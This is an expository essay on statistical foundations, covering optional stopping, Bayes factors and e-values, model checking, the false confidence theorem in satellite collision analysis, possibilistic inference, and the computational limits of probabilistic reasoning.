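Mayo quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield's reply to worries about optional stopping. If the mean might be exactly 150, he argues, a Bayesian should give that possibility a positive probability. The Bayesian then compares "exactly 150" with "some other value", using a prior over the other values that adds up to 1. The Bayes factor against 150 is the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over that prior, divided by their probability if the mean is 150.

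Now let the engineers stop whenever they like. List every sequence of readings at which the Bayes factor reaches some number k for the first time. Each sequence is at least k times as probable under the alternative ($P_1$) as under the null hypothesis ($P_0$). No sequence on the list is the start of another, so their probabilities under the alternative can't add up to more than 1. Therefore

$$P_0(\text{ever reaching } k) = \sum_x P_0(x) \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_x P_1(x) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

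If the mean is exactly 150, the engineers have at most a 5% chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 20, even if they sample forever.

Suppose the prior for values other than 150 is a bell curve centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and single readings again have a standard deviation of 10. After 169 readings, an average 1.96 standard errors from 150 gives a Bayes factor of only 1.9 against 150. To reach 20, the average must be 3.0 standard errors away after 169 readings, 3.5 after 10,000 and 4.1 after a million. If the true value is 150, this threshold rises faster than the average tends to drift from 150, measured in standard errors.

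This makes small differences harder to detect. If the true mean were 150.2, an ordinary test planned for 10,000 readings would reject 150 about half the time, but the Bayes factor would exceed 20 after those readings only 7% of the time. An average 1.96 standard errors above 150 would even favour 150 by about three to one. Mayo objects that spreading the prior widely over the alternative does not control the risk of missing real differences. However, part of the lost sensitivity comes from being free to stop at any time.

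### What Bayes factor tests leave unsolved

In her 2025 paper, Mayo argues that the limit of 1/k covers too few cases for Bayes factor tests to replace significance tests. The limit requires the experimenter to specify both hypotheses in advance. Some researchers instead compare 150 with whatever value fits the data best. The Bayes factor is then exp(z²/2), where z is the distance from 150 in standard errors, and it reaches 20 at 2.45 standard errors. The engineers are certain to reach that distance eventually if they keep collecting data. The proof fails here because each sequence on the list has its own alternative, and probabilities taken from different alternatives can add up to more than 1.

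Mayo says that a researcher who ignores the sampling plan can always find strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null hypothesis. This is correct if the researcher chooses the alternative from the data, but not if they fix a proper prior beforehand.

Searching through the data causes a similar problem. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a researcher looks through 20 independent groups of patients for one that seems to benefit. Each group has up to a 5% chance of giving a Bayes factor of 20 or more, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 64%. A Bayesian might give the chosen hypothesis a low prior probability, but Mayo says the problem is that the search would probably have found some group that appeared to benefit even if the drug had no effect, not that the hypothesis is implausible.

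A better Bayesian answer is to use "one of these 20 groups benefits" as the alternative hypothesis and average the 20 Bayes factors. If one is 20 and the others are about 1, the average is about 2. This restores the limit, but only if the researcher reveals which groups they searched.

The comparison may also leave out the true hypothesis. In an example that Mayo takes from her critics, someone sees one white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The observation rules out the second hypothesis, so the Bayes factor in favour of the first is infinite, though one swan is hardly evidence that the figure is 90%.

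The limit also weakens when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, for instance when the engineers don't know how widely single readings scatter. It then holds on average over a prior for the scatter, but not necessarily for the true scatter. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that a special prior fixes this for some common tests, including the usual test of a mean with unknown scatter, if the stopping rule meets a further condition. The limit is not guaranteed in general, and simulations in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (2014) show it failing.

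Mayo's last objection applies even when the limit holds. Someone who accepts the likelihood principle can use error rates to plan an experiment, but can't count them as part of the evidence once the data are collected. She recommends reporting severity alongside the Bayes factor.

### Betting against a hypothesis

We can use e-values to control false alarms without fixing a stopping rule. An e-value is a number we calculate from the data. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the money held by someone who started with £1 and bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds or worse.

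Suppose Anna bets against the hypothesis that the new valves crack at least half the time. Each valve that survives multiplies her money by 1.5, and each one that cracks halves it. If exactly half of them crack, the average multiplier is 1, and if more than half crack, it is less. With 9 survivors and 3 cracks, she has

$$1.5^9 \times 0.5^3 \approx 4.8$$

Ben would have the same amount, since his reason for stopping doesn't affect the calculation. Anna can look at her £4.80, decide to test more valves, and reject the hypothesis if she reaches £20. Four more surviving valves would take her to £24. If the hypothesis is true, her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%, so she doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop.

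The multipliers come from comparing a cracking rate of 1/4 with one of 1/2, so this e-value is also a Bayes factor. But Anna doesn't have to believe the rate is 1/4. *Safe Testing* (2019) describes the prior on the alternative as "hope" rather than "belief". If the true rate is 45%, Anna's money will tend to shrink and she will probably miss the improvement, but her bad guess doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm.

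When the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, a Bayes factor isn't always an e-value, because an e-value must average at most 1 under every possibility, while a Bayes factor must do so only on average over its prior. Hendriksen and colleagues report that, for any pair of hypotheses, a Bayes factor with a special prior on the null meets the stricter requirement. The resulting guarantee holds when researchers decide after each study whether to run another, but not always when they stop in the middle of one.

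E-values are still reliable only if the null hypothesis correctly describes how valves crack. If Anna's first 12 valves came from one unusually good batch of steel, she could get a large e-value even though most valves of the new design crack.

### When every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian calculation divides all the probability among the hypotheses it considers, and if none of them is true, some false hypothesis must still receive it. Suppose the inspection system considers only two cracking rates for a new design, 10% and 50%, and starts with equal probabilities. The true rate is 30%, and 30 of the first 100 valves crack. The posterior odds, meaning the odds after the data, are then

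$$\frac{0.5^{30} \times 0.5^{70}}{0.1^{30} \times 0.9^{70}} \approx 1{,}260$$

The system is now 99.9% sure that half the valves crack. More data will make it surer still.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain the general pattern. For independent observations, we can measure how far a hypothesis θ is from the truth by

$$d(\theta) = \text{average of } \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y \mid \theta)}$$

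where q(y) is the true probability of an observation y, p(y | θ) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the average is over what really happens. Here d is 0.154 for the 10% rate and 0.082 for the 50% rate. The odds in favour of 50% therefore grow by about 7% per valve, and the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the smallest d. That hypothesis may still be badly wrong about whatever we care about.

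If two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the system considers rates of 40% and 60%, and the true rate is 50%. Each crack multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each survivor divides them by 1.5. The probability of the 60% rate rises to 99% when there have been 12 more cracks than survivors and falls to 1% when there have been 12 more survivors than cracks, and it will keep swinging between these values.

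We could fix both examples by considering every rate from 0 to 1. But the system would still assume that one rate applies to every valve, whereas valves made from the same batch of steel may tend to crack together. Gelman and Shalizi say there are always more models they can't dismiss, however many they think of. Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" doesn't solve this, because that hypothesis doesn't specify how probable the data would be if it were true.

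### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi propose testing the fitted model against the data instead of asking how probable the model is. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets and checks whether they resemble the real one. The inspection system's model would produce 30 or fewer cracks in 100 valves only about once in 1,200 simulations, so something is wrong with it, even though its posterior probabilities did not reveal the problem.

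They used checks like this in a study of American voters. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that it didn't fit, so they let the effect vary, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that a model was true.

Another study examined the effect of redrawing electoral districts in American states. In the usual model, redrawing shifts the result by a constant amount towards one party. A graph contradicted this model, and its replacement showed that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party.

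Gelman and Shalizi regard such checks as error probes in Mayo's sense. They accept that passing a check is evidence for a model only if a false model would probably have failed. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his Bayesian philosophy essentially error-statistical, though underdeveloped.

In *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Mayo (2013) welcomes this but says they haven't shown how severe their checks are. She also warns that a poor fit doesn't show whether the fault lies in the prior or in the rest of the model, so a change that improves the fit may be the wrong one.

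This could happen with the valves. After the failed check, an engineer might replace the two rates with a single rate of 30%, which fits the total of 30 cracks. But if the valves came in two batches of 50, with 5 cracks in one and 25 in the other, a check on the total wouldn't reveal the difference. Mayo recommends a series of tests, each aimed at a different assumption, so the engineer would also check whether the batches differ.

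Gelman replied to a similar criticism on his blog that he uses checks to find problems with a model he would like to use, not to infer a new one. He sometimes keeps a model he knows doesn't fit because he isn't yet sure how to improve it. This answers the objection that he jumps to a particular repair. But when he does repair a model and draws a conclusion from it, as with voters in Mississippi, the new model needs its own tests.

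### Coherent but badly calibrated

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 10% of days. She also gives a 20% chance of no rain, an 80% × 80% = 64% chance of rain on both of the next two days, and so on. Her probabilities are coherent but badly calibrated.

She can also update correctly without her forecasts improving. If she treats each day as a separate toss of a coin weighted 80% toward rain, past weather can't change her forecast, just as the photographs of priests didn't change the coin-toss model's predictions. After 100 days, only 10 of them wet, Bayes' theorem still gives an 80% chance of rain.

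To be coherent, she must even expect her forecasts to be well calibrated, because under her model the share of wet days is certain to approach 80%. Gelman and Shalizi make a similar point about Bayesian learning in general. Even a Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth assigns probability 1 to getting data that will lead her to it.

A calibrated forecaster can also be incoherent. Suppose half of all days are cloudy and half are clear, and it rains on 40% of the cloudy days and 20% of the clear ones. A forecaster gives rain a 30% chance every day, but gives no rain a 60% chance on cloudy days and an 80% chance on clear ones. His forecasts are calibrated, because it rains on 30% of all days and stays dry on 60% of cloudy days and 80% of clear ones. But the two chances add up to 90% on cloudy days and 110% on clear ones, so he would lose money to anyone who bet against him as the betting argument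 describes.

Bayesians sometimes defend optional stopping by appealing to calibration. If the null hypothesis is true in half of all experiments, and the true values in the rest follow the prior on the alternative, then the alternative is true in 20 of every 21 experiments (about 95%) that stop at odds of exactly 20 to 1 in its favor. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that this holds for any stopping rule. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) replies that most Bayesians use priors chosen for convenience, which they wouldn't bet on. If the null hypothesis were true in 99% of experiments, the alternative would be true in only about 17% of those that stopped at these odds, but a Bayesian who had assumed half would still report 95%.

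## Can probabilities make a false conclusion look safe?

A posterior is calibrated on average only if its prior matches the real frequencies. Engineers often have no such prior, and many use a flat one instead. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes how this can make a satellite look safe when it is about to be hit.

### A satellite and a piece of debris

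When tracking data suggest that a satellite and another object will pass close to each other, the satellite's operator has to decide whether to move it. Analysts first estimate the two objects' relative position at their closest approach. They usually project this onto a plane, so the estimate can be wrong in two directions. Suppose the errors in each direction follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If R is the combined radius of the two objects, they collide when the true distance between their centres is less than R.

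The standard calculation treats the bell curve around the estimate as a probability distribution for the true position, which is what a flat prior gives. The probability of a collision is then the share of this distribution inside a circle of radius R. It is highest when the estimate is a direct hit, where it equals

$$\int_0^R \frac{r}{s^2}\,e^{-r^2/2s^2}\,dr = 1 - e^{-R^2/2s^2}$$

If s is ten times R, this is 0.5%. An analyst with tracking data of this quality will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellite is safe, even if it is on an exact collision course.

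Suppose the combined radius is 5 metres and the estimate is that the objects will pass 25 metres apart:

| Tracking error, s | Computed chance of collision | Highest chance any estimate could give |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.001% | 39% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 50 m | 0.44% | 0.50% |
| 100 m | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% | 0.002% |

At first, the chance rises as the tracking gets worse. This makes sense, because the estimate all but rules out a collision when the error is 5 metres, but not when it is 17.5 metres. Beyond about 18 metres, though, worse tracking makes the satellite look safer, because the distribution spreads over a larger area while the circle that counts as a collision stays the same size. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution. Balch and colleagues say that tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres, and can reach kilometres for predictions made more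 than a week ahead, so most encounters are in the range where dilution happens.

The arithmetic would be right if the satellite's path were random. Suppose a satellite is certain to hit something, and its operator can only fire a faulty thruster in a random direction. The wider the range of paths the satellite might then take, the lower the chance of a collision. But recalculating the path from worse data doesn't change where the satellite goes.

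### Lowering the alarm threshold

Operators could respond by taking small probabilities seriously. Balch and colleagues report that a NASA group treats any encounter with a computed probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when s is ten times R, 65% when s is twenty times R, and none when s is more than about 34 times R.

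If D is the estimated distance and s is the tracking error, the computed probability is roughly its highest possible value multiplied by $e^{-D^2/2s^2}$. When the objects are on a head-on course, this factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a tracking error of 50 metres in our example, the computed probability is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5%, and it falls below the 0.044% threshold about 9% of the time. With an error of 100 metres, the range ends at 0.125%, so the threshold misses about 35% of head-on collisions. Once the error exceeds about 170 metres, even the highest possible value is below the threshold, so the threshold misses every head-on collision.

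An operator could keep the detection rate steady by setting a different threshold for each encounter. Balch and colleagues accept that this might work in theory. But the operator would then be relying on error rates and using the computed probability only to rank the possible results.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues attribute this to additivity, which requires the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" to add up to 1. When the tracking is poor, it seems reasonable to have little belief in "collision", but then nearly all the belief must go to "no collision", which the data don't support either. They call a method's tendency to give high probability to a particular false hypothesis "false confidence", and they prove that it isn't limited to satellites.

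Their theorem applies when the unknown quantity θ consists of one or more real numbers that can vary continuously. For each possible set of data, the method must produce a probability distribution for θ that has a density, and the density must have a finite maximum height for almost all data. Most posteriors that statisticians calculate for such quantities meet these conditions. Now choose any true value θ, and any α and p between 0 and 1. There is then a set A that does not contain θ, for which

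$$P_\theta\big(Q_X(A) \ge 1 - \alpha\big) \ge p$$

Here $Q_X(A)$ is the probability that the method gives, after data X, to the claim that the true value is in A, and $P_\theta$ is the frequency of an event over repeated data sets when θ is the true value. If α is 0.01 and p is 0.99, for example, there is a false claim that gets a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of data sets. This holds whatever the size of each data set.

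To prove this, we choose a number η so large that the density's maximum height, which varies with the data, stays below η in at least a share p of data sets. Let B be a region of size α/η around the true value. In those data sets, the probability of B is at most its size times the density's maximum height, and so at most α. Let A be everything outside B. By additivity, A has probability at least 1 − α, but A is false because the true value is in B.

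Only the step from B to A uses additivity. If a method can give little support to both B and A, low support for B does not require high support for A.

The cooling water example shows this. The average of 100 readings had a standard error of 1 degree. Suppose the true mean is exactly 150. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve with a peak height of about 0.4 per degree, so the probability that the mean is between 149.94 and 150.06 can't exceed 0.4 × 0.12, or about 5%. Whatever the readings are, a Bayesian with a flat prior will be at least 95% sure of the false conclusion that the true mean is more than 0.06 degrees away from 150.

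### Which false claims are affected?

This example isn't alarming, because nobody expects such readings to locate the mean to within 0.06 degrees. The theorem proves only that some false claims are affected, and the proof uses claims that are false by a very small margin. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the mere existence of such claims is no cause for concern, and look for cases that would matter in practice.

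They found that the problem is worse for products and ratios of unknown quantities. In one example, the true means of two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10. An analyst takes 100 readings of each, with a standard deviation of 1, and uses a flat prior. In more than 80% of data sets, the posterior assigns at least 95% probability to the false claim that the ratio is outside the range from 6 to 14. The standard error of each average is ten times the smaller mean, so the data contain very little information about the ratio. A sensible conclusion would be that it could be almost anything, but the analyst becomes confident that it is not near 10.

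A false conclusion can also look safe when someone fits a straight line to data. In *Possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2025) simulates sets of 25 points from a line that crosses zero at −3. A standard Bayesian analysis tends to give a high probability to the false claim that the crossing is above −1.

Ryan Martin, a statistician and one of the theorem's three discoverers, gives a partial explanation in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024). A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does. Assuming bell-curve errors and a flat prior, Martin proves that if the true value is on the edge of a convex region with a curved boundary, the false claim that it lies outside the region is subject to false confidence. "No collision" is a claim of this kind, because the positions that count as a collision form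 a disc.

To see why, suppose the two objects will only just touch, so that their true relative position is on the edge of the disc. The posterior probability that the true position lies beyond the tangent to the disc at that point is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it exceeds 95% in exactly 5% of data sets. "No collision" covers everything beyond the tangent plus the rest of the area outside the disc, so its probability is always higher and exceeds 95% in more than 5% of data sets. When s equals R, the probability of no collision never falls below 60%.

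Claims with a straight boundary don't have this problem. "The true mean exceeds 150" is an example, because it covers everything on one side of a single point. If it is false, a flat-prior posterior gives it a probability of 95% or more in at most 5% of samples. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) extends this result to a wider class of claims. Martin suspects that every claim about a non-linear function of the unknowns has the problem to some degree, but he hasn't proved it.

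*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2019) concedes that some of the affected claims are too trivial to matter, but says the problem is that analysts generally don't know which claims suffer from false confidence. A posterior distribution is attractive because it answers any question about the unknowns, but whoever writes the software can't foresee what its users will ask.

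### Measuring plausibility by a maximum

Martin's alternative is the possibilistic inferential model, which gives each claim a lower and an upper probability and needs no prior. It begins with the relative likelihood $L_x(\theta)$, which is how probable a value θ makes the data x, divided by the highest figure that any value achieves. The model then calculates a contour function:

$$\pi_x(\theta) = P_\theta\big(L_X(\theta) \le L_x(\theta)\big)$$

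The contour of θ is the probability, if θ were the true value, of getting data that fit θ no better than ours do. This is a p-value for θ. The value that fits best always has a contour of 1.

The average for the cooling water was 152, so the contour at θ is the share of a bell curve lying at least |152 − θ| standard errors from its centre on either side. It is 1 at 152, about 0.32 at 151 and 153, and about 0.05 at 150 and 154.

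The upper probability of a claim is the highest contour among the values that would make the claim true. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of the claim's negation. Mathematicians call this kind of upper probability a possibility measure. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add.

Among values up to 150, the contour is highest at 150, where it is about 0.05. The lower probability that the true mean exceeds 150 is therefore about 0.95, compared with a flat-prior posterior probability of 0.98.

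| Claim about the true mean | Lower probability | Upper probability | Probability, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds 150 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Exceeds 151 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Exceeds 152 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Exceeds 153 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Between 151 and 153 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 |

These upper probabilities break Cox's negation rule. "Exceeds 150" and "exceeds 151" both have an upper probability of 1, but their negations have upper probabilities of 0.05 and 0.32. Still, they don't expose a bettor to a Dutch book if he buys bets at the lower probability and sells them at the upper one. Martin (2026) explains in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* that a possibility measure defines a credal set, which contains every probability function that never exceeds the measure. The flat-prior posterior for the cooling water is in this set.

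For satellites, the contour at a position d metres from the estimated one is $e^{-d^2/2s^2}$. If the estimated distance D is greater than R, the nearest position that would mean a collision is D − R away, so the upper probability of a collision is $e^{-(D-R)^2/2s^2}$. Here are the results for the same 25-metre estimate:

| Tracking error, s | Probability of no collision, flat prior | Lower probability of no collision |
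|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 99.999% | 99.97% |
| 17.5 m | 98.5% | 48% |
| 50 m | 99.6% | 8% |
| 100 m | 99.9% | 2% |
| 800 m | 99.998% | 0.03% |

Worse tracking no longer makes the satellite look safer. The lower probability of a collision is 0 in every row, and with an error of 800 metres the model gives almost no support to a miss either.

### The validity condition

An inferential model is valid if it meets this condition for every false claim A and every α, where $\underline{\Pi}_X(A)$ is the lower probability of A after data X:

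$$P_\theta\big(\underline{\Pi}_X(A) \ge 1 - \alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

A false claim can then get a lower probability of 95% or more in at most 5% of data sets, which rules out false confidence.

Martin's model meets the condition because its contour is a p-value. At the true value, the contour falls to α or below in at most a fraction α of data sets. Every true claim includes the true value, so its upper probability is at least as high as the contour there. A true claim is therefore unlikely to get a low upper probability, so its false negation is unlikely to get a high lower probability. This guarantee depends only on the contour at the true value, so it covers every claim about θ at once, including claims chosen after seeing the data.

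The contour depends on how often other data would have occurred, so it also depends on the sampling plan. Anna and Ben, who tested 12 valves under different stopping rules, would get different contours from the same three cracks. A reasoner who accepts the likelihood principle can't use this model.

Satellite operators can have the same protection without the full theory, because ordinary confidence regions are also valid. Balch and colleagues suggest drawing a region that extends four standard deviations around each object's estimated position. Each region contains the object's true position 99.9% of the time. The operator moves the satellite whenever the gap between the two regions is smaller than the objects' combined radius. This rule misses at most 0.23% of impending collisions, however poor the tracking is. It assumes that position errors follow a bell curve and have no systematic bias,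 and Balch and colleagues warn that these assumptions may fail for predictions made too far ahead.

### If collisions are rare

A Bayesian can reply that most close encounters are harmless, so a low probability may be correct. Suppose debris is equally likely to cross the plane at any point within many kilometres of the satellite. The flat prior then describes a real frequency. With a tracking error of 50 metres, about one in 200 encounters estimated to be direct hits ends in a collision, which matches the calculated probability.

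Even so, every encounter that ends in a collision had a computed probability of 0.5% or less. The two facts are about different groups, as they were for the factory's pressure test. The Bayesian asks how many encounters with this estimate end in a collision, while false confidence concerns the probabilities analysts calculate for the encounters that do.

A probability of 0.5% doesn't have to look safe either. If losing the satellite costs 10,000 times as much as moving it, the operator should move it whenever the probability of collision exceeds 0.01%. With a tracking error of 50 metres, this rule catches about 98% of head-on collisions. With an error of 400 metres, the estimated probability never exceeds 0.008%, so the operator never moves the satellite. If the flat prior is right, moving it would not be worth the cost, because he would have to do so at least 12,800 times to prevent one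 collision, which would cost more than losing the satellite. He would do better to pay for more accurate tracking, and Balch and colleagues also advise collecting more data when there is time.

This reply works if the prior is accurate. Balch and colleagues go too far in concluding from their theorem that, on the use of probabilities for fixed unknowns, "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong". In his 2019 paper, Martin accepts that false confidence is no concern when there is genuine prior information. He objects to priors that people choose because they lack such information. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres, which may look neutral, gives "collision" a starting probability of about one in 8 million because the disc is small. If someone has steered the other object towards the satellite, that figure is far too low. With a tracking error of 50 metres,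 the computed probability would still be no more than 0.5%.

Martin also argues that a posterior rarely rises far above its prior. Calculated from the prior, the chance of a thousandfold rise is at most one in a thousand. But that chance is averaged over all encounters, nearly all of which are misses. If the tracking error were only 1 metre, the probability of a head-on collision would rise almost to 1, even with the same prior. The danger comes from using a diffuse prior with poor data.

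Another objection is that operators know in advance which question they care about, so they don't need a method that is safe for every claim. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that a confidence distribution can be safe for that one question even though it is additive. A confidence distribution spreads probability over the possible distances to match frequentist error rates. The paper's distribution puts some probability on a distance of exactly zero, so its density has no finite maximum and the theorem doesn't apply.

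With an estimate of 25 metres and a tracking error of 50 metres, this lump would be 88%. A probability that high would get the operator's attention, and the method controls the error rate for the question of whether the objects will collide. But if debris crosses at random, fewer than one in 200 of these encounters ends in a collision. Someone who took the 88% for the chance of a collision would overestimate it by a factor of about 200.

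### What validity costs

A method that gave every uncertain claim a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 would be valid but useless. Martin therefore also wants his models to be efficient, meaning that they extract as much information as they can from the data. He cites a proof that, under the usual conditions, his model loses no efficiency in large samples, so its confidence regions become as small as those of the best standard methods.

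Some individual claims still get less support. If the average is two standard errors above 150, "exceeds 150" gets a lower probability of 0.95, compared with a probability of 0.98 under the flat-prior posterior, however many readings the engineers take. To reach 0.98, the average has to be 2.33 standard errors above 150 instead of 2.05, which takes about 28% more readings for the same true mean. The flat-prior posterior was already safe for claims of this form, so the stricter requirement helps the engineers only if they also make other kinds of claims.

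The drawback is greater when a problem has several unknowns and only one of them matters, because taking the maximum over the others keeps the model valid but can make its conclusions vague. Martin illustrates this with Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants. The goal is to estimate the average difference in height without knowing how much the differences vary. Martin gets a narrower range by ranking values of the average alone before calculating the contour, and the result matches the standard t-test. But each question needs its own ranking, and the method works less well when there are many other unknowns. The calculations can also be slow, since the simplest method simulates many data sets for every value on a fine grid.

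For satellites, the drawback is unnecessary manoeuvres. Suppose an operator wants to miss at most one in 1,000 collisions, and so moves the satellite whenever the upper probability of a collision exceeds 0.1%. With a tracking error of 50 metres, he has to move it whenever the estimated distance to the debris is below about 190 metres. If debris crosses at random, about one in 1,500 of these manoeuvres prevents a collision. With an error of 800 metres, he has to move it whenever the estimated distance is below 3 kilometres, and only about one manoeuvre in 355,000 prevents a collision.

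Martin doesn't expect statisticians to give up probability soon. As a compromise, in his 2026 paper, he proposes that they use one probability function from the model's credal set whose 95% regions contain the true value 95% of the time. This function is additive, so it loses some of the model's protection against false confidence. In the cooling-water example, the function is the flat-prior posterior that gave "exceeds 150" a probability of 0.98.

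## Can real computing systems follow the rules of probability?

### A question with a settled answer

You can estimate the probability that 8,051 is prime without working out whether it is. About one number in nine of this size is prime, but 8,051 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 42% of the numbers this size that pass those three tests are prime, so 42% seems a reasonable probability.

Cox's requirements don't allow a reasoner whose information includes the rules of arithmetic to be uncertain about a calculation it hasn't done yet. They require logically equivalent statements to have the same plausibility and all certain statements to have the highest value. The rules of arithmetic imply that 8,051 is 83 × 97 just as surely as they imply that 1 + 1 = 2, so the reasoner must give "8,051 is prime" a probability of 0 before it has done any division.

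Bayes' theorem also can't describe how your probabilities should change when you work out a mathematical fact. If you discover that 8,051 isn't divisible by 7, your probability that it's prime should rise from 42% to about 49%. But Cox's reasoner already assigned probability 1 to 8,051 not being divisible by 7, and learning something with probability 1 changes nothing.

Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of its information. Suppose a colleague multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and shows you only the product. The product determines the smaller prime, so Cox's requirements allow only a probability of 0 or 1 for "the smaller prime ends in 3". No known method would let an ordinary computer find that digit in your lifetime. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so most people would give that statement a probability of 25%. Faster computers would not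 remove the problem altogether, because mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the axioms.

Van Horn's version of the theorem uses a simpler logic, in which a program can always get the answer by counting truth assignments. But 300 symbols have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ truth assignments, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

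### The cost of an exact answer

A Bayesian network avoids listing all those combinations by giving each statement a small table of probabilities that depend on a few other statements. If each of 300 yes-or-no statements depends on at most three others, the network needs at most 2,400 numbers. These numbers determine the probability of every combination, but calculating a particular probability from them can still take far too long. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every network.

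Calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Suppose 300 switches are each set by tossing a fair coin, and the puzzle is to find a setting that meets a long list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 19 is off, or switch 230 is on". A Bayesian network can represent the switches, the conditions and the statement "every condition holds". The probability of that statement is the share of switch settings that meet all the conditions, so it is above 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether such puzzles have solutions is a standard NP-hard problem, and a program that could quickly calculate exact probabilities in any network could also solve that problem quickly.

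An approximate answer would often be good enough. If we simulate a network 10,000 times, we can usually estimate a statement's probability to within about 0.01. But a reasoner needs probabilities given its evidence, and only the simulations that match the evidence help estimate those. If the evidence had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, we would need about a billion simulations to get one match.

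Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. Suppose a program could always estimate the probability that a switch is on, given that every condition holds, to within 0.49. That is barely better than always answering 0.5, but it would be enough to find a solution. If the estimate for switch 1 is 0.5 or more, the true probability isn't 0, so some solution has switch 1 on. If the estimate is less than 0.5, the true probability isn't 1, so some solution has switch 1 off. We can fix the switch accordingly and move on to the next one. After 300 estimates we have a solution, if there is one.

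These results describe the worst cases, and many networks are easy. Peharz notes that the amount of computation grows exponentially with a network's tree-width, which roughly measures how tangled its connections are. A chain of 300 statements has a tree-width of 1. A square grid with 20 statements on each side has a tree-width of 20, so the computation must handle about a million combinations at a time. With 300 statements on each side, the number is again about 10⁹⁰.

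### Exact answers from a restricted model

Peharz works on probabilistic circuits, models designed to keep inference fast. A circuit combines simple probabilities using only multiplication and weighted sums. It may multiply only parts that concern different variables and add only parts that concern the same variables.

Suppose 90% of valves are made from good steel and 10% from bad steel. In good steel, 1% of valves crack and 2% leak. In bad steel, 30% crack and 40% leak. Cracks and leaks are independent within each type of steel. To find the probability of a crack, we ignore leaks by replacing their probabilities with 1:

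$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.30 \times 1 = 0.039$$

For a crack and a leak together, we put the leak probabilities back:

$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \approx 0.012$$

Dividing the second result by the first gives a 31% probability that a cracked valve also leaks. A circuit with thousands of variables works the same way, and the time needed grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

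Using circuits restricts the choice of models. Some probability functions that fit in a small Bayesian network need an enormous circuit. If we could quickly turn every network into a small circuit, inference would not be NP-hard. The designer therefore has to accept a bigger circuit or a less accurate description of the world. The circuit's answers are exact only for the model. Some questions, such as which combination of faults is most probable, need further restrictions on the circuit.

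Ordinary neural networks, by contrast, are fast because they usually learn only one task. Peharz points out that a network trained to predict a label from some measurements can't work out a missing measurement from the others. A circuit can do this because it represents all the variables together. Its answers are also coherent, since they all come from one probability function.

### A market in mathematical claims

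Circuits don't solve the problem of 8,051, because a reasoner can be unsure of a calculation even when its model of the world is perfect. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such reasoners in *Logical Induction* (2016).

*Logical Induction* describes a market in one-unit bets on mathematical statements. Every day, a theorem-proving program publishes more results, and another program sets a price for each statement. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them, and the paper proves that a computable program can produce such prices.

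*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this forces the program to learn. If there is an efficient way to spot a pattern in mathematics, a trader can use it to make money until the prices reflect the pattern. For example, $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number n. Suppose the market kept charging 0.9 for a bet on each new case. A trader could buy one bet, wait for the proof, collect 1 and buy the next. It would never risk more than 0.9, but its gains would grow without limit. The prices must therefore approach 1 before the proofs arrive, because that is when the trader buys.

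The prices approach the frequency with which statements of a given kind are true when traders can find no further pattern in them. For example, if no efficient trader can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10%. So a program can reasonably be unsure of a statement even when the rules of arithmetic already determine whether it is true.

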